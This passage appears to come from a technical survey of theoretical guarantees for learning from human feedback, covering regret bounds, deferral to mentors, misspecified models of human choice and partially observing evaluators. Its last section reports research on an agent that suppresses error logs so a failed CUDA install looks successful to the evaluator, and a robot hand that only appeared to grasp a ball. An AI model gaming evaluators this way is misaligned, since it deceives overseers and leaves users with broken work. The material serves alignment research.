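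Suppose legal questions make up 1% of the training prompts, and a policy has a regret of 1 on them and 0 on all other prompts. Its average regret is 0.01. If legal questions make up 30% of prompts after deployment, the average regret rises to 0.3. In general, average regret can grow by at most the largest factor by which any prompt becomes more common. If a kind of prompt never occurred in training, that factor is infinite and the guarantee gives no information. The KL and χ² penalties don't help here because they are also averages over the training prompts.

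Zhu and colleagues' argument extends to new prompts under strong conditions. Their algorithm takes a prompt distribution as input. The theorem uses the training distribution, but the proof also works for any other known distribution. The factor Λ then measures how well the old comparisons cover the best policy's responses to the new prompts. Shared features can make Λ small even for unfamiliar prompts, but the developer must know the new distribution in advance, and the same reward weights must apply to both distributions.

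The results for tasks with many steps also exclude changes in the environment. Zhan and colleagues estimate unknown transition probabilities from the data, which adds a second error term, but they assume that the policy will run in the environment that produced the data. The reward-transfer method of Hao and colleagues, described earlier, allows a new environment, but only with suitable source data and a correct anchor.

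A deliberate distribution shift is harder to handle than a known one. A user who searches for prompts that make a system misbehave chooses them after training, so the developer has no fixed distribution to plan for.

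## Regret bounds when the learner keeps asking people

A learner that can keep asking people questions does not depend on the coverage of an old dataset. It acts, asks people to compare some of the results, updates its estimate of the reward, and acts again. If the policy moves towards a response that the reward model overrates, that response appears in later comparisons and people can correct the error. However, the learner makes its mistakes while it is in use, so theorems about this loop usually bound the regret summed over all T rounds.

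### Dueling bandits

The simplest version is the dueling bandit from the first section, where the learner picks two of K options each round and sees only which one won. With two options, the better one wins with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the learner incurs regret Δ in each round in which it tries the worse one. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(T)/(2Δ²) duels are enough to identify the better option with an error probability of at most 1/T. For T = 1,000,000 rounds and Δ = 0.1, that is 691 duels and a total regret of about 69. Afterwards the learner can pair the better option with itself, which adds no regret.

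If Δ = 0.001, the same formula gives 6.9 million duels, more than the million rounds available. The learner may never find out which option is better, but choosing the wrong one every time would produce a regret of only 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is √T. This is why regret grows like log T when the gap between options is fixed, and like √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the worst case over all gaps.

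### Asking only where candidate rewards disagree

Wang and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps by placing an interface between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards. The interface starts with the whole class of candidate rewards and a recording τ₀ of one random run. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface works as follows:

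1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise, it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every remaining candidate r. If all the values lie within g(ε) of each other, it returns one of them. As before, g(ε) is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate.
3. If they don't, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the link function.
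4. It discards every candidate whose squared errors on the labels collected so far add up to more than a fixed limit.

Measuring every reward relative to τ₀ shifts all returns by the same constant, so it does not change which policy is best.

The proof counts how often step 3 can happen. Each time, the surviving candidates agree closely with all earlier labels but still disagree about τ. The eluder dimension d of the reward class limits how often this can occur, and for linear rewards it is roughly the number of features. Each occurrence takes on the order of d/(α²g(ε)²) comparisons, where α is the smallest slope of the link function. Multiplying this by the limit on occurrences gives the d²/(α²g(ε)²) in the first section. The number of episodes is the same as the reinforcement learning algorithm would need if it could see the true reward.

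For a small MDP in which people compare single moves, the bounds are of order

H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons

With 20 states, 5 actions, 12 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound comes to 17 million episodes and 3.7 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. People would receive the comparisons in at most 100 batches, one for each state-action pair. The bound is probably loose, since estimating each of the 100 rewards separately with a standard error of ε/H, or 0.008, would take about 7 million comparisons. Even that is far more than any team of contractors could supply for such a small problem.

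Comparing whole trajectories makes the constants much worse, because returns can then differ by as much as H, and at that difference the slope α is only about e^(−H). For H = 12, the factor 1/α² rises from 26 to about 26 billion. Wang and colleagues also modify one reinforcement learning algorithm directly, so that it plans with the most favourable reward and transition probabilities that fit the data. For a broad class of problems, the modified algorithm's cumulative regret on the true reward is of order √T, but the bound contains 1/α, which still grows exponentially with H.

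### Exploring with random noise

Optimistic planning of this kind usually takes too much computation, even when the states fit in a small table. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use random noise instead. They assume a linear MDP with d features. In each round the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and adds noise, mostly in the directions that past comparisons have covered least. It also adds noise to its estimates of later reward, then plans as if the noisy estimates were correct. It runs one trajectory from the new policy and one from the previous round's policy. People compare the two only if the estimated difference between their rewards varies by more than a threshold across random rewards drawn from the same noise distribution.

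Regret here counts the true reward that both policies lose, as is standard for dueling bandits. Comparing with a recent policy helps limit regret because the two policies improve together. A fixed comparison policy that lost 1 each round would add a million to the regret over a million rounds.

Lowering the threshold reduces regret but requires more questions. If the threshold is T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, regret over T rounds is of order T^(1−b) and the number of questions is of order T^(2b). For a million rounds, leaving out constants, b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 questions, and b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 with a million questions. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and others showing that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off as T grows.

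The constants matter more than the rate for any realistic number of rounds. Besides the term in √T, the regret bound contains a term of order d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) · κ^(3/2), where κ = 1/α is about e^H. This term does not grow with T, but for 10 features and 10 steps it is about 3 × 10²⁰. The two policies together can lose at most 20 per round, so the bound gives no information until T exceeds 10¹⁹. The theorem does establish that an efficient algorithm can achieve the √T rate.

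*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) improves the constants and drops the assumption of a linear MDP. It requires only a reward that is linear in d features and a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. The regret, again measured on the true reward of both policies, is of order √(κd³T) up to logarithms. For 10 features, the factor d^(3/2) is about 32, while the d³ in Wu and Sun's leading term is 1,000. But κ still grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in return.

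A second version of the algorithm collects pairs of trajectories in batches and selects the comparisons that would reduce uncertainty most. The number of batches grows only as d log T, so several people can answer at once and training doesn't have to wait for them after every round. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with computer-generated answers, this version did about as well as learning from the true reward and needed far fewer comparisons than asking about every pair. In the worst case, achieving a regret of √T still takes a number of questions proportional to T.

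### Logarithmic and bounded regret

In the log T bound of Wu and colleagues, the value includes the KL penalty (see the first section). Their learner is greedy, meaning it adopts the best penalised policy for its current estimate. It needs no deliberate exploration because the penalty keeps every response at least e^(−1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy.

The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors. Near the best penalised policy, the loss is proportional to the squared error of the estimate, which is of order 1/t after t comparisons. Over T comparisons, the total loss therefore grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which is of order 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T comparisons is about 2√T.

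A policy can have small regret of this kind and still lose a lot of true reward. If the reference policy gives two responses, worth 1 and 0, equally often, then with β = 1 the policy that maximises penalised reward gives the worthless response 27% of the time. Over a million rounds, it loses 269,000 in true reward but has zero penalised regret. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 45, but the factor e^(1/β) in the regret bound becomes very large. The bound also leaves out the second response in each comparison, which always comes from the reference policy.

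*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures regret in true reward, but only for the response that the current reward model ranks first. The learner keeps sampling random responses to collect comparisons, and this regret excludes the quality of those responses. On this measure, greedy RLHF has bounded regret, meaning the total never exceeds a constant, however many rounds there are.

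The dueling example shows how this is possible. Suppose the learner compares both options forever, with Δ = 0.1, and incurs a loss only when the option it currently ranks first is the worse one. After n duels, the probability that it ranks the worse option first is at most e^(−0.02n), so its total expected loss is at most 5, however many rounds it plays. By the usual standard, the same learner loses 100,000 in a million rounds, because every duel includes the worse option.

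Kang's theorem assumes a margin like Δ, meaning that under every candidate reward, the best response to each prompt must beat all others by at least some fixed amount. Two equally good phrasings of the best answer would violate this assumption. The constant in the bound can also be enormous. For pairwise comparisons it contains a factor of e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 1, the factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. In Kang's simulation with six actions, regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, so the bound greatly overstates the regret there.

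| Work | What the regret counts | Growth with T | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, direct version | True reward of the current policy | √T | 1/α, about e^H |
| Wu and Sun | True reward of both policies | √T | √κ, about e^(H/2), and κ^(3/2) in a fixed term |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | True reward of both policies | √T | √κ |
| Wu and colleagues | True reward minus KL penalty, current policy only | log T | e^(1/β) |
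| Kang | True reward of the top-ranked response | None | e^(8B/β) |

In their reward-based forms, all five results assume honest answers that follow a known link function.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

As discussed in the first section, total regret can be small even when a learner has rare, serious failures. A regret bound of √T allows up to 1,000 failures that each add 1 to the regret over a million rounds, and up to 10,000 over 100 million rounds, so the number of failures allowed keeps growing even though the allowed rate falls.

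Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage one failure can do. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, proposed a condition in a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, for example because people can notice a problem and retrain the system before it does serious damage. Good average performance is then enough. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, and none of them can destroy more than a millionth of the total value at stake. Regret equal to 1,000 decisions would then lose at most 0.1% of that value.

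*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example where the condition fails. An agent has two actions, a and b, and may be in either of two worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it acts.

Suppose the agent's first action is a with probability q. In the second world, that action springs the trap and loses all T units of reward, so the expected regret is at least qT. In the first world, it is at least (1 − q)T. The two bounds add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one world, or 500,000 for a million rounds. No algorithm can avoid this without outside information. Comparisons after the fact don't help, because in Wang and colleagues' protocol people judge only trajectories the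 agent has already carried out.

The regret bounds above avoid the problem by starting every episode afresh, so the learner loses at most one episode to a trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good regret bounds for broad classes of such tasks eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. This exploration is harmless in a simulator but dangerous in surgery.

### Deferring to a mentor

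One solution is to let the agent hand over a decision to someone who knows better. In Kosoy's setting, an advisor can take any action on the agent's behalf while the agent watches. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. In the trap example, a single delegation is enough because the advisor takes the safe action, which reveals which world the agent is in.

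Kosoy's agent considers N hypotheses about how the world and the advisor behave. It samples one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates the action to the advisor.

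Kosoy proves that over a horizon of h rounds, regret relative to the best policy is of order h^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a million rounds gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. But the regret bound also grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, and assuming the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound gives no information for horizons below 10¹³ rounds. The theorem assumes that one of the N hypotheses is true and that the agent knows the reward function, so it concerns learning what is safe, not what people want.

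*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they form a countable set that contains the true world. The agent keeps the most probable world-models until their total posterior probability reaches p, then follows the policy with the best worst-case value over those models. It defers to a mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor would do sufficiently better under a model sampled from the posterior. In the trap example, with both worlds equally likely and p above 50%, the agent keeps both worlds. Each action has zero value in one of them, so the agent defers to the mentor.

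Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove a safety result. Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of disaster. Then

P( the agent ever causes E for the first time ) ≤ (1 − p) / w_E

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, it predicts every observation as well as the true model does, so no observation before E is evidence against it relative to the true model. If p is high enough, it stays among the models that the agent considers, and it assigns zero value to any policy that triggers E immediately. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance, as long as the class of models includes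 one that detects it.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If w_E is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires p = 0.99999999. The guarantee also doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how many questions the agent asks or how soon it matches the mentor. The agent is impossible to compute except for very simple classes of models, and it needs to observe its reward, which must never fall below some positive level.

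*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never observes its payoffs and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs across rounds, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

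This standard is much stricter than ordinary regret. If each round's risks add up to 1,000, as a √T bound allows over a million rounds, the chance of surviving every round is at most e^(−1000). Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as T grows.

To make use of past answers, they assume local generalisation. If π is the mentor's policy and μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y in situation x, then for all situations x and x′

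|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Each situation is a list of features. When the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, copying adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The agent doesn't need to know L.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent either keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient. The class can have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees the right answer after each guess. Or it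 can have finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on complexity, provided that no small region of situations is too likely in any round. Rules such as "act if x exceeds a threshold" meet only the second condition. Under either condition, their algorithm's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In this model, the agent's actions can limit what it achieves later only by causing a catastrophe. A 2025 sequel by Plaut and others removes that restriction. It covers any MDP, including those with irreversible transitions, and proves that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Falling into a trap early would add regret proportional to T, so such accidents must become less and less likely as T grows.

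| Work | What the mentor must be like | What the agent knows about reward | Standard of comparison | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Always safe, and optimal with probability above ε | The reward function | The best policy | Order h^(1/4) over h rounds |
| Cohen and Hutter | One of a countable set of policies, and never causes the disaster | Observed rewards | The mentor, eventually | Probability goes to zero, at no stated rate |
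| Plaut and colleagues | From a known, learnable class, with local generalisation | Nothing | The mentor | Share of rounds goes to zero |

An agent that matches its mentor is only as safe as the mentor. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Over a million rounds, the mentor has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and so does an agent with zero regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition.

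## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

To do better than its mentor, a learner has to work out what the mentor was aiming for, which requires a model of how people turn what they want into choices. Most theorems on learning rewards assume this model is correct. If it is wrong, more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A learner could try to infer both the reward and the model of how a person chooses from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

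For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. One such planner, p, produces π whatever the reward is, which proves the claim.

Suppose a person ordering a snack in the morning for later always picks an apple over crisps. In the afternoon, with both on the table, the same person always picks the crisps. The first three explanations below are degenerate ones that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy. Most people would give the fourth.

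| How the person chooses | Morning reward (apple, crisps) | Afternoon reward (apple, crisps) | What a system with this reward would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner: takes the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Whatever the person picks |
| Anti-greedy planner: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite of what the person picks |
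| Plans well, but gives in to temptation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | The apple both times |

All four explanations predict the choices perfectly, so watching more of them cannot rule any out. Observing the person in other environments doesn't help, because the degenerate explanations extend to any new behaviour in the same way. Answers to comparison questions are also choices, so the problem applies to them too. For any policy the system adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

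### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward.

Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a million bits long. Applying a planner to a reward that together explain the policy computes that policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. The greedy pair needs only the policy's program and two short instructions, one that gives a reward of 1 to the action the policy would take and 0 to all others, and one that takes the action with the highest reward.

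The fourth explanation must also specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. If that takes 50 bits more than the greedy explanation, a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit makes the greedy explanation about 10¹⁵ times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information is needed, but they don't prove it. Their main evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them. In one experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. If observers can split the same behaviour into goals and mistakes in different ways, any particular split contains information that the behaviour does not.

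Another part of the result doesn't depend on that step. Any pair (p, R) has a counterpart with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before using it. The counterpart predicts the same behaviour and needs only two additional negations, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

The most obvious weakness of the argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that encodes the right explanation as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a reward, have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But designing a language that favours the right explanation would require already knowing a lot about that explanation. For a learner trained on human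 writing, "gave in to temptation" might be a short explanation, because people describe each other that way. In that case, the missing information would come from the writing.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and a different one in others.

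### What further assumptions can do

People constantly attribute goals and mistakes to each other, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include judgements about what counts as a mistake.

A modest assumption can be enough to choose between the explanations. If choices made in advance better reflect what the person wants than choices made at the table, the fourth explanation is the best one. Someone who thinks the afternoon choice shows what the person really enjoys would assume the reverse and infer a preference for crisps. More data on the person's choices would not settle which assumption is right.

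Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, although her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and think she probably will, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his hand is better because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But they would first need to know which parts of her brain activity represent the cards, which again requires assumptions.

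Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). Most methods instead assume a simple planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, in the hope that it is accurate enough.

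### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in a model of how people choose are harmless for a learner with unlimited data. The learner finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the model were right. An error is harmless if every such reward has the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies the same way.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
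|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-causal-entropy behaviour | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

The optimality model is not robust to any error in its assumption about how people choose, because the learner infers the best actions directly from behaviour. Any change in those actions therefore changes the learner's conclusion.

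Wrong assumptions do much less harm under the Boltzmann model. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the person takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. No value of β produces these frequencies from the true rewards. The learner still identifies the best action, but it ranks the third action above the second. If the best action later became unavailable, the system would pick the third and get a reward of 0 instead of 0.5.

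This tolerance doesn't extend to systematic mistakes. The person with the snacks takes the crisps every afternoon, so if the apple is really better, the best action is not the most common one. A Boltzmann learner would infer a preference for crisps, and observing more afternoons would only strengthen that conclusion.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The robot in the earlier example earns 5 for the direct route, or 0 for going to Stop and 6 for the last leg of the detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, it takes the detour 60% of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.8 could infer rewards of 5 for the direct route, 13.4 for going to Stop and −10 for the last leg. The detour then seems to return 13.4 − 8 = 5.4, which fits the observed 60%. But at the true discount factor, these rewards give the detour a return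 of only 13.4 − 9 = 4.4, so the learner would favour the direct route. Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through redistribution, as on the slippery grid.

### How large the resulting errors can be

This analysis counts two rewards as either equivalent or different, so it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the distance between two rewards. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and close to 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between the learned and true rewards is below 0.5.

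As with transfer to a new environment, the proof relies on rewards of unlimited size. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8, it favours the wrong route only if the reward for the last leg of the robot's journey is below −40. A developer who knew that no reward was larger than 10 in absolute value could rule out this failure.

Skalse and Abate also prove that slightly inaccurate observations of behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking, for any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. But such a reversal can do little harm. Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.02. With β = 1, the person takes it 50.5% of the time, so underestimating that frequency by one percentage point reverses the ranking. Acting on the wrong ranking loses only 0.02, but the distance is 1, the maximum, because it is calculated after rescaling all rewards to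 a standard size. Requiring the rewards to have a minimum size wouldn't exclude this example, because adding the same constant to both makes them larger without affecting any choice.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the model predicts from the true reward. They begin with a negative result for continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but from whom the learner infers a badly wrong reward. This person is unusually likely to take the exact actions in the dataset and far less likely to take actions that differ even slightly. They consider such a person unrealistic.

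Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward in the reward parameters θ with strength at least c. Then

expected value of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL

where θ* holds the true parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average of −log(probability of the person's choice) under the model. The estimate θ̂ minimises L, and the curvature makes L(θ*) − L(θ̂) at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². At the true parameters, L exceeds the entropy of the person's choices by exactly the KL divergence, and no parameters can bring L below that entropy. So L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at most the KL divergence.

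Suppose one of two options is better by 1. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the person picks it 73% of the time. If the person actually picks it 80% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.013. When differences in reward can be as large as 3, c is 0.045, and the inferred difference can be wrong by at most 0.75. The inferred difference here is 1.39, an error of 0.39. If the person instead picks the worse option 60% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 0.24 and the bound on the error rises to 3.3, which is too weak to show which option is better.

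Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself when the discount factor is wrong. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, their bound is 7.3. A model that guessed at random among the four actions would have a KL divergence of at most 1.4. The bound shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the mistake in the discount factor, but it is too loose to give much information about the error's size.

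This result only seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data and Skalse and Abate do not. Suppose the learner knows the robot's rewards for the direct route and for going to Stop, and only has to infer the reward for the last leg, which is 6. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.8, it infers 6.75, and if it assumes 0.89, it infers 6.07. A small mistake in the discount factor now causes only a small error in the reward, because the learner can no longer pick extreme rewards that also fit the data.

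Hong and colleagues' experiments also each had one unknown number. In small grid worlds, it was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip. In the game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad. Ten people played a version of the game, often crashing because they failed to allow for gravity, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. This is encouraging, but the experiments don't test what happens when many rewards fit the demonstrations.

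The curvature condition can also fail in ordinary situations. In Hong and colleagues' example of a 3 × 3 grid, going up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave this condition mostly unexamined. They add that rewards with similar parameters can still rank policies in opposite order.

### When the learner does not know the link function

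For comparisons, the corresponding assumption is the link function. As mentioned in the first section, two candidate link functions can be enough to leave the best policy undetermined. Wang and colleagues prove this with three outcomes. People prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time, and s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time. One candidate is the logistic function. The other is 0.5 + x for differences in reward x of up to 0.3, and rises with a slope of 0.516 after that. Both fit all three frequencies:

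| Link function | Reward of s₁ | Reward of s₂ | Reward of s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Now let action a lead to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ otherwise, while action b always leads to s₂. Under the logistic function, a is worth 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.02, so b is better. Under the other function, a is worth 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.005, so a is better. (The published proof gives the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 the other way round, which makes b better in both cases.)

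Using the wrong function matters little here, but only because the two functions are similar. If the learner's only assumption were that the link function increases with the difference in reward, the probability of s₁ at which a becomes better than b could be anything from 50% to 100%.

An unknown link function does little harm when the system can choose an outcome directly. People prefer s₁ to each of the others more than half the time, so s₁ has the highest reward under any increasing link function that gives 50% for equal rewards. As with faultless rankings, problems arise when outcomes are random.

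If people prefer s₁ to some outcome m exactly as often as they prefer m to s₃, then m's reward is halfway between those of s₁ and s₃, whatever the link function. With enough intermediate outcomes, a developer could measure the rewards on a common scale and check the assumed link function against them.

### Bias in a hidden fraction of cases

People's answers may also be reliable on most questions and biased on a few. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, studies this case with three parameters. The share of prompts with biased feedback is α. The strength of the bias, ε, is how far the answers on those prompts depart from 50–50. The average reward that a policy loses if it handles the biased prompts incorrectly is γ (not a discount factor here).

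There are two possible worlds, with different rewards on the biased prompts. In one, people pick the better response there with probability 1/2 + ε, and in the other with probability 1/2 − ε. Gaikwad proves that after n questions, any learner's expected regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² for small ε

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.11γ after 1,000 questions and less than 0.0001γ after 10,000. The bound shows that rare and weak biases take many questions to detect, but it doesn't rule out detecting them.

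Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the biased prompts. The learner collects people's answers only on flagged prompts and follows the majority. For the same α and ε, about 230 answers reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, but the learner has to go through about 23,000 prompts to find that many flagged ones.

However, this result needs more than the flags. Suppose that on the biased prompts, people pick response A over response B 60% of the time in two possible worlds. A is better in the first world and B is better in the second, so people pick the better response 60% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. Gaikwad's calculation treats each answer as showing whether the person picked the better response, but a real learner gets only the choice itself, so its data would be the same in both worlds, with or without the flags. If the stakes are the same in both, it would lose at least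 γ/2 in one of them, however many questions it asked.

To remove the barrier, the learner also needs some answers that are known to be right more often than wrong. Flags would then show which prompts to collect them on. If experts are right 90% of the time, 15 of their answers on flagged prompts are enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. Without flags, experts would have to answer about 1,500 prompts to cover 15 biased ones.

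### The case for explicit assumptions

Skalse, whose work with Abate produced many of these negative results, still considers such theory worth pursuing. Optimising a reward can take a system far beyond what people already know how to do, while imitation can't, so Skalse expects developers of very capable systems to need a reward they can trust. Demonstrations are also far more plentiful than comparisons. It would be valuable to know whether a roughly accurate model of people is enough to learn from them. A negative answer would be just as valuable as a positive one, because researchers could then give up on the approach. Skalse thinks behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for very powerful systems, and wants quantitative guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can audit.

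A developer can audit some of the assumptions in this section in that way. They can calculate whether the learner's own model satisfies the curvature condition, test a link function with intermediate outcomes, and run experiments on how people discount the future or what they believe about their environment. But they can't confirm from behaviour alone that people choose what is best for them more often than anything else. A good fit to the data isn't evidence that people do this, since a Boltzmann model that infers a preference for crisps also predicts the afternoon choices well.

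## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can give wrong feedback even if they choose exactly as the learner assumes, because they may be mistaken about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it looked like a grasp.

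The theorems so far assume that evaluators see the whole trajectory. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of it.

### Learning how good things look

In this model, a trajectory produces an observation o, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about which trajectory lies behind it and compares the returns they expect:

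P(o preferred to o′) = σ( β( E[G | o] − E[G | o′] ) )

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's comparisons as if they were about the trajectories themselves. It therefore learns G_obs, the average of the true return G over the evaluator's belief after seeing a trajectory's observations. Let J_obs(π) be the average of G_obs under policy π. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the policy that RLHF rates best is the one that maximises J_obs. More data only give a more precise estimate of how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator. DPO has the same problem because it fits its implicit reward to the same comparisons.

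In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA with normal logging or suppress the error messages, so that the log doesn't show a failure. The total return is 1 if the agent installs only the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, −4 if the CUDA installation visibly fails, and −5 if the failure is hidden.

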